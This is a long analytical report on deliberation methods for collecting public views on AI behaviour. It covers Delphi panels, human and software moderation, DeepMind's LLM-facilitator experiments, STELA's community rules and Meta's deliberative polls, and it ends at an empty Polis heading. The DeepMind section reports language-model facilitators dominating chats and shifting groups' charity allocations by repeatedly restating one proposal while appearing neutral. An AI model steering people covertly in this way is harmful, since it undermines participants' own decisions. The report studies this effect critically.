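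In an early experiment by Dalkey and Helmer (1963), seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to reduce American arms production by a given amount. Their estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and narrowed to between 167 and 360 by the end, but nobody could check whether they were right.

Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed the experiments up to then in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*. Where researchers could check accuracy, Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two.

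These studies mostly concerned forecasts and facts. On a question of preference, such as how blunt a chatbot should be, answers may converge only because people have seen the median. Delphi organisers often ask those far from the median to explain themselves, which produces useful reasons but also makes it easier to agree with the median than to dissent. The method removes the advantages of a loud voice or a senior job title, but it gives organisers influence because they decide which reasons everyone else reads. They should keep the first-round answers and, if there is room, pass on every reason.

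### What a human moderator adds

Unlike a set of rules, a human moderator can notice that a quiet member keeps starting a sentence and giving up, or that two people mean different things by "helpful". Moderators can also ask someone to explain a vague remark, calm an argument and politely stop a member who is talking at length.

All of this gives moderators ways to steer the discussion. A moderator who thinks chatbots should name a political party when users ask for one might ask supporters of that view to say more, ask opponents whether they have finished, and then sum up the supporters' case better than they did. The moderator would not have to state an opinion, and may not even realise they are steering the group. Leaders swayed many of the meetings in São Tomé and Príncipe, but the Deliberative Poll in Tanzania showed no sign of such bias, so a strong effect isn't inevitable.

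Stanford's Center for Deliberative Democracy gives its moderators a one-page list of guidelines, which Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) summarise in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*. Moderators should encourage everyone to talk, but they shouldn't express opinions, add outside information, push for consensus or ask for a show of hands. People in the minority would learn from a show of hands how few they are before the discussion has finished. Under the guidelines, moderators also shouldn't correct false statements. This keeps them neutral, but it would be a bad rule for a group judging medical advice with no other source of facts. Deliberative Polls provide briefing materials and a panel of experts, so corrections don't depend on which moderator a group gets.

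More moderation doesn't necessarily make people trust a process more. *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation* (Perrault and Zhang, 2019) describes a three-week written forum in which 510 Singaporeans discussed population policy with either high or low moderation. In the high-moderation version, a moderator could also organise the discussion into a visual map of topics. People in that version rated the resulting policy as less legitimate and other participants' claims as less valid. The effect on the perceived fairness of the procedure was only marginally significant. These ratings are opinions, so they don't show whether moderation made participants' influence more equal. People in groups that mostly agreed with the government's policy also gave higher fairness scores, which suggests that these scores partly reflect how pleasant the discussion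 was.

Organisers can look for moderator bias by assigning moderators to groups at random and having each moderator run several groups. If ratings rise by 0.8 in one moderator's groups and by about 0.2 in everyone else's, the organisers should listen to the recordings. With only five groups per moderator, though, a gap like that could be due to chance.

### How the Stanford platform runs a discussion

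The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform replaces the moderator with software that mostly manages time and turns. Its developers built it for Deliberative Polling, and Gelauff and colleagues report that more than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025. Groups usually have 8 to 15 members and talk by video. A session goes like this:

1. The software fills rooms at random from the people who have arrived. Latecomers often end up in the same rooms, so the assignment is not fully random.
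2. Participants watch instructions and introduce themselves, which also gives them practice with the controls.
3. An audio prompt introduces each topic. The screen shows arguments for and against it that the organisers checked beforehand.
4. Anyone who wants to speak clicks a button and joins a queue that everybody can see. Each turn lasts up to 45 seconds by default, after which the speaker can rejoin at the back.
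5. Someone with an urgent point can interrupt for 15 seconds, which pauses the speaker's clock. They must then wait 15 seconds before interrupting again.
6. Any member can propose moving to the next topic, which starts a private poll. The group moves on if more than half of those who respond agree, with at least two votes in favour.
7. Many sessions end with 15 minutes in which members write, rank and edit questions for a panel of experts.

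The group has limited control over the agenda. The software asks whether the group has covered the arguments when a topic has used 90% of its time, and again at 100%. At 120%, it moves the group on regardless, except on the last topic, which ends at 100%. Human supervisors can watch several rooms at once and step in if someone is abusive or has technical trouble.

The queue stops long speeches, but it doesn't make speaking time equal. A 40-minute discussion has room for about 53 full turns. If ten people all keep rejoining the queue, they get about five turns each, but if only three ever click the button, they get nearly 18 each and the other seven get none. The developers tried a weighted queue, which was slightly more equal, but chose the simple one because people preferred being able to see how it worked. Shaping Our Future, where men spoke longer than women, used this platform.

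#### Private nudges to quiet members

The software sends private on-screen messages to draw in people who never click the button. It typically messages anyone who hasn't spoken for three minutes, and it messages everybody after 20 seconds of silence. Some messages ask what the person thinks, while others mention the listed argument the group has discussed least. A private message spares people the embarrassment of a moderator calling on them in front of everyone.

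The software also skips some nudges at random, which creates a control group. *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (2024) compared the two:

| | Nudge sent | Nudge skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Occasions | 27,899 | 5,222 |
| Requests to speak | 2,929 (10.4%) | 332 (6.4%) |
| Actual contributions | 2,625 | 301 |

Nudges slightly raised the chance that a participant would ask to speak within 30 seconds. The increase was about four percentage points, or roughly one extra request for every 25 nudges. By the fourth nudge, the effect was about the same as sending nothing, and the paper recommends fewer, better-timed messages. Because the comparison covers only those 30 seconds, it can't show whether nudged participants spoke more over the whole session or whether anyone took up their points.

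From February 2025 to February 2026, a fault kept the nudges off participants' screens while the software logged them as shown. Anyone who analysed those logs without knowing this would have concluded that nudges have no effect. Organisers should test what participants see rather than rely on the software's logs.

### The trials in Finland and Nepal

The best test of whether software can replace a moderator is the Finnish Citizens' Parliament of November 2023. Its organisers invited a random sample of 30,000 people, and 671 took part. They discussed drug policy and taxes on fuel and motoring. The organisers, who according to Sitra's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* included Åbo Akademi University, the Finnish Parliament and Stanford, randomly assigned people to one of three settings:

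- in person, with a human moderator
- on an ordinary video call, with a human moderator
- on the Stanford platform, without one

Gelauff and colleagues report that opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three settings. The two online settings differ in more than the moderator, since the platform also has a queue, timers and a structured agenda. The trial therefore supports replacing a moderator with a platform that has all of these features, but not simply removing the moderator from a video call.

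A later trial in Nepal compared the platform with meeting in person. In May 2025, 268 people joined 90-minute discussions of agricultural policy on an audio-only version of the platform. The Finnish findings mostly held, despite more technical problems. Participants couldn't see the nudges at the time, so nudges can't explain why the platform did about as well as meeting in person.

Both studies were still under review when Gelauff and colleagues described them. Gelauff helped develop the platform and is an author of the Nepal report, so an independent replication would be valuable.

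### Why similar average shifts don't show equal influence

Two formats can produce the same average shift in opinion even if one lets a single person lead and the other doesn't. In this invented example, five people rate a reply on a 7-point scale:

| Person | Before | Everyone moves up together | Everyone moves halfway to E | Views are reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
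| C | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 3 |
| E | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Mean | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Kendall's τ | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The mean rises by one point in all three cases. When everyone moves up together, the most likely cause is something they all read or heard. When everyone moves towards participant E, E may have dominated the group or had the best argument. When the views are reshuffled, people have changed their minds in different directions, which the influence of a single leader doesn't explain.

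Kendall's τ, in the last row, measures how far discussion preserves the order of people's opinions:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

The rank correlation is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if the order reverses completely. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) propose it as a measure of "opinion mixing" in *Beyond Polarization* and apply it to two large online Deliberative Polls, with 6,342 and 1,529 participants. It detects the reshuffled group, which the average doesn't. But it can't distinguish a group that shifted together from one that followed E, because the order stays the same in both. The spread of ratings can distinguish them, because it halves when everyone moves halfway to E and stays the same when everyone moves up by the same amount.

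Averages across many groups can hide even more. If vocal members raise the mean by a point in ten groups and lower it by a point in ten others, the average shift is zero, the same as if nobody had changed their mind. Organisers comparing two formats should also check how far the groups' means move apart during discussion. If they move much further apart in one format, vocal members may have more influence there. But the groups may also have heard different arguments, so organisers still need the regression on speaking shares to connect the difference to who talked.

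### Google DeepMind's experiments with language models

The Stanford software never summarises what people say or comments on it. A language model can do both. Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the effects in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), in which 879 people in groups of three divided real donations among charities.

In each of three rounds, group members saw three charities drawn from a list of nine and privately divided a budget among them. They then discussed the split by text chat for five minutes and divided the budget again in private. The researchers paid out $7,200 according to the final answers, giving more weight to groups that agreed more closely. This scheme gave people a reason to take the task seriously but also a reason to agree, so developers who want honest preferences shouldn't copy it.

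The first experiment, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators, each with the same short instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini, and every group took part in three kinds of round, in random order. One kind had no facilitator. In another, the model summarised views and suggested next steps. In the third, it looked for specific problems, such as uneven participation or agreement without reasons, and stepped in with a question. The researchers told both facilitators not to introduce their own ideas.

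| Second experiment | No facilitator | Summarising facilitator | Problem-spotting facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean consensus before discussion (0–100) | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Mean consensus after discussion | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Gain in consensus | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Turns by the three people together | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Variance in turns within a group | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Facilitator's share of all words | 0% | 59% | 48% |
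| "I felt heard and understood" (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Share given to Global Fund for Women | Baseline | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |

#### Consensus and turn-taking

Neither facilitator significantly increased consensus. With 225 groups, the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, so it would probably have detected any effect that wasn't small. The paper describes the effects as consistently positive, but consensus rose slightly less in groups with the problem-spotting facilitator than in groups with no facilitator.

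The facilitators didn't make participation more equal either, as the variance in the number of turns people took hardly changed. The problem-spotting model flagged uneven participation 277 times and selected inviting quieter members to speak as the response on 251 of those occasions, although it didn't necessarily send a message each time. Part of the reason may be that participation was already fairly even. Without a facilitator, people took five turns each on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. A group of ten with two silent members would be a harder and more useful test.

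By this measure, the facilitator was usually the most vocal participant. In the first experiment, where the instructions were looser, Gemini wrote 82% of the words in its chats, GPT-5 mini 85% and Claude 65%. The people in Claude's groups also took slightly more turns, yet participants liked Claude the least of the three.

#### Why people preferred a facilitator

In the second experiment, participants significantly preferred having a facilitator. Inclusivity, which the paper's abstract gives as their primary reason, was the most common reason only if the two facilitators' results are added together. Of the comments from people who preferred the summarising version, 141 praised its structure and 90 mentioned inclusivity. For the problem-spotting version, 134 praised its questions and 106 mentioned inclusivity. People who preferred no facilitator mostly said that their group already agreed.

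Many people credited the model with including everyone, although turns were no more equal and the scores for feeling heard were no higher. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". That may be a little harsh, because a person whose point appears in a summary has received some acknowledgement, even if they didn't speak more. But a developer can't use such comments, or people's wish to have the facilitator back, as evidence that everybody had equal influence. That wish may also partly reflect novelty.

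#### How restating a proposal can move the money

The facilitators changed some of the results. Groups gave Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. The 5.5-point drop is about a sixth of the roughly 33 points each charity would get in an equal three-way split.

The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance. Nine charities and two facilitators make 18 comparisons, but both differences had p-values below 0.001, so chance alone probably doesn't explain them. The p-values could still be too small if the test treated members of the same group as independent.

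After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators kept repeating participants' proposals, including unusual ones. In a chat from the first experiment, one person proposed giving 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to a charity for orphans. Another had chosen to split the money evenly between the animal charities (50/50/0) but offered to change. The third favoured animals without giving numbers. Gemini then mentioned the 50/50/0 split in five consecutive messages in under 90 seconds, and by the end all three had accepted it. Gemini also asked whether anyone wanted to leave something for the orphans, and the person who began with 40/40/20 volunteered to switch after the first mention of 50/50/0. The group might have agreed on that split anyway, but Gemini's repetition turned one person's tentative choice into the proposal that the others had to respond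 to.

When a facilitator's summary repeats a number, the number acts as an anchor and the repetition makes it seem more popular than it is. Both effects also help vocal participants. The facilitator's apparent neutrality may make them stronger, because people expect a summary to report what the group thinks.

In another chat, GPT-5 mini steered the group more directly by listing three splits before anyone had proposed one, and a participant chose "option b". The group ran out of time without agreeing. The instructions in the second experiment forbade the model to suggest numbers, but it could still repeat participants' numbers.

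The restating mechanism fits the transcripts, but the researchers didn't test it separately. They could compare a facilitator that is allowed to repeat numbers with one that can only ask questions. A third version could list every proposal once, in random order, with the number of people who support it. If repetition is the cause, the shift should be largest with the facilitator that can repeat numbers.

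#### What the experiments leave open

A facilitator may have more to offer in an hour-long discussion, where people get tired, drift off the subject or quarrel, than in a five-minute one. The facilitator would also have more time to guide the conversation.

Even without a facilitator, the median group finished with a perfect consensus score of 100, which left little room for improvement. The paper describes this as high baseline agreement, but the median before discussion was only about 51. People started with different views and reached agreement easily, perhaps because the payment rule rewarded it and few felt strongly about the charities. Groups would probably find it harder to agree about abortion or religion. Participants who said they cared more about the allocations were less likely to prefer having no facilitator.

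No group had a human facilitator, so the experiments can't show whether a person would have done better or steered less. The models were also small, fast ones from 2025, run without their slower reasoning modes.

### The case for AI facilitation

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland make the opposite case in a 2026 position paper, *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*. They argue that good deliberation currently reaches very few people. A citizens' assembly typically has 50 to 200 members, while open online forums reach many more people but are taken over by the loudest users. AI could help, at little extra cost per person, by prompting people to reflect before they post, summarising thousands of contributions, and moderating discussions that nobody could afford to staff.

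Enríquez and colleagues say that AI should preserve people's freedom to decide, encourage respect, give everyone an equal chance to contribute, and support citizens without replacing them. They count pressure towards a particular conclusion as a violation of people's freedom to decide, and they warn that summaries often under-represent minority views.

The DeepMind facilitators didn't meet some of these conditions. They didn't make participation more equal, and they shifted some allocations while appearing neutral. The facilitators in the second experiment influenced allocations without deciding anything themselves, which weakens the assumption that a model will be harmless as long as it leaves the decisions to people. These results don't refute the argument, which concerns what AI should do and mostly involves far larger groups. Summarising thousands of comments, or drafting statements for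 people to vote on as the Habermas Machine does, is also a different job from joining a live chat.

Enríquez and colleagues warn that satisfaction is a poor measure of deliberation because users may prefer being validated to being challenged, and Parisi and colleagues found much the same.

The cost argument against human moderators depends on group size. If participants earn $15 an hour and a moderator earns $50, the moderator adds a third to the cost of a ten-person group but more than doubles the cost of a three-person one. For groups of ten, a trained moderator may be affordable, and the Stanford platform is a cheaper option supported by randomised evidence. A language model makes most sense when there are many small groups that would otherwise have no facilitator.

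A developer who uses a language model to facilitate discussions for preference data should at first give it only procedural jobs, such as keeping time and inviting people who haven't spoken. It shouldn't repeat anyone's score or say which reply the group seems to favour. The developer should also count the model's words along with everyone else's, and run a random share of the groups without it. The developer can then compare the two sets of groups to see whether, and by how much, the model shifts the ratings, and decide whether to keep the facilitated labels before training on them.

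## Live sessions about how AI should behave

Researchers have used two kinds of live session to ask people how AI should behave. STELA, a Google DeepMind project, had small groups judge particular chatbot replies and turned their objections into rules. In deliberative polls run with Meta and other companies, Stanford researchers have asked hundreds of people about general proposals, such as letting a chatbot use someone's old conversations.

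### How STELA ran its sessions

People from marginalised groups often bear the harms of new technology but rarely get a say in its design. To hear from some of them, *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) recruited 44 Americans between November 2022 and January 2023: 12 women, 12 Southeast Asian participants, 11 African American participants and nine Latina/o/x participants. Each community had its own two video sessions of four to six people.

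The researchers chose what the groups would discuss. Experts on online abuse listed the stereotypes and insults that each community faces, and a language model then generated conversations in which a user provokes a chatbot into remarks on those themes. From hundreds of conversations per theme, the researchers picked six to ten for each session. They avoided replies that were obviously harmless or very toxic, both to protect participants and because borderline cases give people more to discuss. In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a computer science PhD. The chatbot says the user would probably qualify, but after the user mentions five years of work as a software engineer, it changes its answer and says the user is "no longer considered underprivileged".

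The work then went like this:

1. Before the session, participants spent about 30 minutes rating the replies on a 7-point scale from "not appropriate" to "fully appropriate" and writing down their reasons.
2. In the 90-minute session, a professional moderator who knew about language models took the group through the same replies, asking people to explain their ratings and respond to one another. A researcher stayed off screen to help with technical questions.
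3. After discussing each reply, everyone rated it again without seeing the others' scores.
4. At the end, the group talked about how the session had gone. In each community's first session, the moderator also asked which themes were missing, and the researchers used the answers when choosing replies for the second.

Participants appeared on video but went by only two letters instead of a name. Each of the 44 earned $150, a total of $6,600, not counting the cost of the moderator, the experts and the researchers' time. Each group had eight replies to discuss, which left at most 11 minutes per reply, or about two minutes per person.

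### From objections to 38 rules

Two of the researchers took notes and turned what people said into rules. When a participant complained that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean", for example, they wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. They worked separately, then compared their lists and kept even the rules that only one of them had noted. They merged similar rules from different sessions, which left 38. Outside experts checked that the wording was faithful to the participants' comments.

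Keeping every rule makes sense if the aim is to find problems, because an objection can be right even if only one person raises it. But the resulting list is a poor record of what a group thinks, because one participant's remark can become a rule that looks as well supported as a view that all four communities shared. Bergman and colleagues also based their rules on objections and suggestions for better replies, so if one member of a group of five criticised a reply and the other four defended it, only the criticism would lead to a rule.

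This gives a talkative critic more influence than a talkative defender. The moderator made sure people took turns, which probably helped, but someone who used every turn to object could still supply a large share of the rules.

The private ratings could fix much of this. Each rule could come with the number of people who proposed it and the share of the group who rated the reply inappropriate before and after discussing it. A developer would then know whether a rule had broad support or came from one person with an unusual but possibly important concern. The article's main text gives no figures for the ratings, so it doesn't show whether the discussions changed anyone's mind.

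### How STELA's rules differ from developers' rules

Bergman and colleagues compared their 38 rules with three sets that developers had written: 57 for Anthropic's Claude, 23 for DeepMind's earlier chatbot Sparrow, and 11 for Meta's Llama 2. They sorted all the rules into ten categories. A rule could go into more than one category, so the 38 rules produced 47 category assignments.

| Category | STELA (47 codings) | Claude (82) | Sparrow (24) | Llama 2 (15) |
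|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Considerate | 12.8% | 15.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Humble (makes no unfounded assumptions) | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Factual | 10.6% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| Harmless | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Honest | 10.6% | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Formal | 2.1% | 3.7% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Respects human rights | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |
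| Deferential (puts humanity's interests first) | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |

These rulesets date from 2022 and 2023, and Anthropic has since replaced its list, so the table can't show what today's developers overlook.

Even for its time, the comparison exaggerates some differences. None of Claude's rules were counted under impartiality, but some may still address discrimination, because the human rights category includes freedom from discrimination and the harmlessness category includes harmful stereotypes. STELA's rule against prejudice towards racial, cultural or religious groups was counted under impartiality. Rules with similar purposes can therefore be counted in different categories because of their wording.

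The choice of replies also affects which rules participants propose. Participants looked at conversations about stereotypes and unequal treatment, from which the researchers had removed the most toxic material, so they had much more reason to ask for fairness than for a ban on threats or advice about weapons. They didn't see a chatbot trying to gain power, so it's not surprising that no rule mentions it.

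Particular comments support the case for STELA more than these percentages do. A chatbot said that African Americans are underrepresented in technology because of the digital divide, which it attributed to socio-economic factors. One participant called this "partly correct" but said that it left out states that "don't provide the same services to black schools". A Southeast Asian participant thought the scholarship chatbot should have admitted that it couldn't judge the user's eligibility and suggested someone who could. Participants in a women's group pointed out that a reply about the wage gap ignored women who don't want children or can't have them. A developer checking only for insults would probably have approved all three replies.

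All four communities wanted accurate information with sources, and a chatbot that avoids stereotypes, personal opinions and assumptions about the user. Helpfulness accounted for eight of the 30 codings from the Southeast Asian groups but only two of the 21 from the women's groups. This is weak evidence that the communities have different priorities, since each had only two sessions and discussed its own set of replies. The women's groups might have raised helpfulness more often if they had read about the scholarship.

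### What discussion added to STELA

Bergman and colleagues credit deliberation with adding context and reasons to the rules. That seems plausible, but STELA had no comparison group of people who rated the replies on their own. Its rules also differ from the developers' in who wrote them, which replies prompted them and whether people talked first. Any of these could explain the differences in content.

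For a direct test, researchers could recruit more people from the same communities, show them the same replies and ask them to write down their reasons without meeting anyone. They could then derive rules from those reasons in the same way and compare the two lists.

STELA's participants wrote down their reasons before they met, which provides some of the data for a cheaper test. Someone who hasn't seen the transcripts could derive rules from those written reasons alone. If 30 of the 38 rules appear, the sessions added at most eight. If only ten appear, the sessions probably brought out many of the others, although part of the gain may come from spending another 90 minutes on the same replies rather than from the discussion.

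Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that the process was neither fully deliberative nor fully participatory. Participants didn't have to agree on how the chatbot should behave, and they didn't have to write the rules or use the chatbot. The researchers also leave open whether community rules would reduce harm better than developers' rules. Finding out would require training similar models on each set of rules and asking people from these communities to judge the results, preferably people who hadn't helped write the rules.

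### How Meta's deliberative poll worked

A deliberative poll is better suited to measuring how many people hold a view. In October 2023, Meta, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, asked people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States which principles should guide chatbots. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the recruitment and results.

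The polling company YouGov first surveyed about 16,000 members of its panels, of whom 5,476 said they were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and assigned the other 1,502 to control groups, which would answer the same survey twice without attending. 1,545 people took part, and 1,108 controls completed the second survey.

Participants received briefing materials, checked by an advisory committee, with arguments for and against 38 proposals. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, they met over a weekend in 166 video groups of about ten, moderated by Stanford's software rather than by people. Each group prepared questions for panels of experts with competing views. Afterwards, participants took the survey again.

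The groups did not have to reach a joint decision, so a participant could hear nine people say they wanted humanlike chatbots, stay silent, and still oppose the idea in the survey.

Chang and colleagues seem to go too far in calling the participants "highly representative" and applying the results to each country's general population. Only 9.4% of the people YouGov surveyed took part, and they had joined an opt-in panel and then agreed to spend a weekend talking about AI. Weighting corrected for age, gender, education and, in the US, race, but not for interest in AI. Less than a year after ChatGPT's release, about 60% of participants had already used it or something similar, probably well above the share in the general population.

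### How opinions changed

The clearest change was that support fell in all four countries for a proposal that chatbots should use someone's past conversations to improve the service, even without that person's knowledge.

| Country | In favour before | In favour after | Change in average rating | Change beyond the control group's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 41.6% | 30.2% | −1.06 | −1.15 |
| Germany | 33.7% | 24.7% | −0.91 | −0.46 (not significant) |
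| Spain | 44.9% | 37.9% | −0.70 | −0.49 |
| United States | 43.7% | 34.0% | −0.97 | −0.60 |

The last column subtracts the control group's change from the participants' change. In the US, participants' average rating fell by 0.97 and the control group's by about 0.37, nearly two fifths as much. In Germany, the control group's average rating fell by about half as much as the participants'.

After the event, between 78% and 88% of participants in each country supported using past conversations if users knew about it and could read and delete their history. The average rating rose by 0.99 more than the control group's in Spain, 0.57 more in Brazil and 0.51 more in the US. In Germany, the difference was not significant.

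Most opinions moved less. Of the 144 possible changes (36 ratings in each of four countries), 30 differed significantly from the control group's: 11 in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the US. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about seven. Chang and colleagues argue that unchanged opinions matter too, since people kept them after hearing the counterarguments. This is fair if the aim is to learn what people think after considering an issue. But a developer who wanted only the average opinion could have got much the same answer to many of these questions from an ordinary survey.

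Some changes were specific enough to affect a chatbot's design. The share of Americans who wanted a chatbot to say that it was a bot in every reply fell from 33.6% before the event to about 19% afterwards, while support for periodic reminders rose from 27.2% to about 37%. People may have realised that a notice in every message would be annoying.

#### Net changes and "don't know" answers

In Spain, the share of participants who wanted humanlike chatbots rose from 37.7% to 53.7%. The share against them fell by 7.9 percentage points, the undecided middle by 2.4 and the "don't know" answers by 5.7. Chang and colleagues conclude that 16% of Spanish participants changed their minds, but 16 points is only the net change. Some new supporters may have had no opinion before, and other participants may have moved in the opposite direction.

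Support and opposition can both rise when fewer people answer "don't know". Another Meta forum, on AI glasses, asked participants whether the glasses should work out what to record but ask the wearer's permission first. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that support rose from 41.3% to 46.0% and opposition from 29.4% to 32.9%, because "don't know" answers fell from 14.9% to 4.4%. The average rating hardly changed. Someone who saw only the support figure might think discussion had made the idea more popular.

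A developer should store "don't know" as a separate answer, because for training data it matters whether discussion changed an opinion or created one. If the developer leaves it out of the first survey and compares the averages before and after discussion, the result will mix new opinions with changed ones.

#### How much participants learned

Deliberative polls aim to show what an informed public would think. Over one weekend, the share of American participants who knew that chatbot "hallucination" means producing false information rose from 34.0% to 49.6%. The share rose from 39.5% to 60.0% in Germany and from 25.3% to 32.7% in Brazil. Despite these gains, half of the Americans still didn't give the right answer, and only 24.4% could say what kind of data language models learn from, up from 19.5%.

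Someone can have a sensible opinion about romantic chatbots without knowing how a company uses people's conversations, but that use is part of what they have to judge when the question is about privacy. Organisers could report the opinions of participants who passed the relevant knowledge question alongside everyone else's. If the two sets of opinions differ a lot, the full group's answer probably isn't what a better-informed public would say.

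### What the control groups leave open

The control groups received no briefing materials and heard no experts, so subtracting their changes from the participants' changes gives the effect of the whole event. To isolate the effect of discussion, Meta's forum would also have needed a group that only read the materials, like the one in the health-policy trial.

The participants may also have differed from the controls. About 39% of invitees took part, while about 74% of the controls completed the second survey, so participants were probably keener. In Germany, the two groups' average ratings already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 questions before the event. For example, participants gave an average rating of 3.77 to letting informed users do whatever they like with chatbots, including having romantic relationships, while the controls gave it 4.83. Participants' average then rose by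 0.53, about half the initial gap.

Subtracting the control group's change adjusts for different starting points, but not for groups that would have moved in different directions anyway. Of the people they invited, the organisers sent the second survey only to those who attended. If they had also sent it to those who stayed away, they could have compared everyone they invited with everyone in the control groups. Differences in who attended would bias that comparison less, provided that assignment was random and most people answered.

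The significance tests also don't account for which discussion group each person was in. If changes within a group had a correlation of 0.1, 393 Americans in groups of ten would provide about as much information as 207 independent people. The largest effects would probably remain significant after correcting for this, but some of the smaller ones might not.

Chang and colleagues report results by country, gender, age, education and experience with chatbots, but not by discussion group or how much each person spoke, so their figures can't show whether people followed the most talkative members. The 166 groups should provide enough data to test this if the platform recorded who spoke.

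### Later forums

Meta's next forum, in October 2024, was about AI agents, which carry out tasks for people as well as answering questions. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the Stanford centre that houses the lab, reports that about 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed 19 proposals, and that there were about 1,000 controls. Participants preferred actively choosing what an agent remembers about them to accepting a default or answering once. They also wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing anything.

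The forum on AI glasses followed in November 2025, with 319 Americans. Opposition to glasses that select what to record without the wearer's input rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Support for recording only on the wearer's instruction rose from 72.5% to 85.5%. The share who thought workplaces and schools should set their own rules for the glasses rose from 62.7% to 80.4%. These figures show the changes among participants, without subtracting changes in the control group.

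#### More favourable views of AI

After every one of these forums, more people said that AI had a positive effect on their lives. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab lists ten results from nine countries, with increases ranging from 1.1 percentage points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. Meta sells AI products and helped to organise the events, which is a fair reason for scepticism. But people may also have learned about useful applications, or tried a chatbot because the event made them curious. In the 2023 forum, the share of American participants who had used one rose from 59.5% to 71.3%.

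Expert vetting reduces the risk of slanted briefing materials but doesn't measure it. Organisers could have two teams write the materials, one sympathetic to the company and one critical of it, and randomly assign each group one version. Comparing the groups' opinions would then show how much the result depends on who wrote the briefing.

The same figures suggest that opinions can date quickly. Before discussion, 49.8% of American participants in 2023 saw AI as having a positive effect on their lives, compared with 38.2% in 2025. This 11.6-point difference is larger than the change during either event. The two forums recruited different people and covered different topics, so public opinion may not have changed that much. Still, a developer should repeat some of the questions before training a new model on a three-year-old poll.

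#### The Industry-Wide Forum

Also in November 2025, 503 people in the US and India discussed AI agents in a forum that involved Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The method was much the same. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if agents protected their privacy or needed their approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them about its norms rather than guessing.

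Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Neither account gives percentages or before-and-after figures, so readers can't tell whether 55% or 95% of participants wanted to approve an agent's actions, or whether they already felt that way before the event. A developer would need to know both before making approval a default setting. Meta refers readers to a separate Stanford report for the details.

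Stanford has announced another Industry-Wide Forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of topics. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's project list, *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*, doesn't include any results from it yet.

### What the companies did with the results

The companies' public statements mostly describe the forums as a way to understand what people expect. Meta calls public consultation an important step and hopes the Industry-Wide Forum will be a blueprint for further collaboration. In the Stanford announcement, Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, says the forum shows how companies and researchers can work together to make agents responsive to people's needs. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, says the findings underline the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which her company already focuses on.

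None of these statements mentions a model, training dataset or product setting that changed because of a forum. The companies may have made such changes without announcing them, but outsiders can't check whether the participants influenced anything.

Part of the difficulty is that some findings concern product features, which preference training can't add. "Chatbots should let users delete their history", for example, is an instruction for a product team. Other findings could be used in training. Participants' wish that agents ask about cultural norms could become a constitutional principle, or guide annotators who compare an agent that asks with one that guesses. Someone would still have to decide how often an agent should ask, since people may like the idea in a survey but find it tiresome in practice.

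A company could show that a forum influenced it by publishing its old rule, the forum's finding, the new rule and the results of testing the model on the same requests before and after the change. For cultural norms, it could report how often each version of the agent asked before making an assumption. The evidence would be most convincing if participants disagreed with what the company had already planned. If a company already wanted agents to seek approval before spending money, a forum that recommends the same thing can't show whether the company would have listened to a different answer.

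## Collecting written statements and votes from large groups

Participants in Meta's forums rated proposals that the organisers had written. In other projects, participants write the proposals and vote on each other's. Thousands can take part without meeting, and nobody can interrupt or go on too long. But only a minority of participants write anything, and the software and the organisers determine how many people see each proposal.

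### How Polis works

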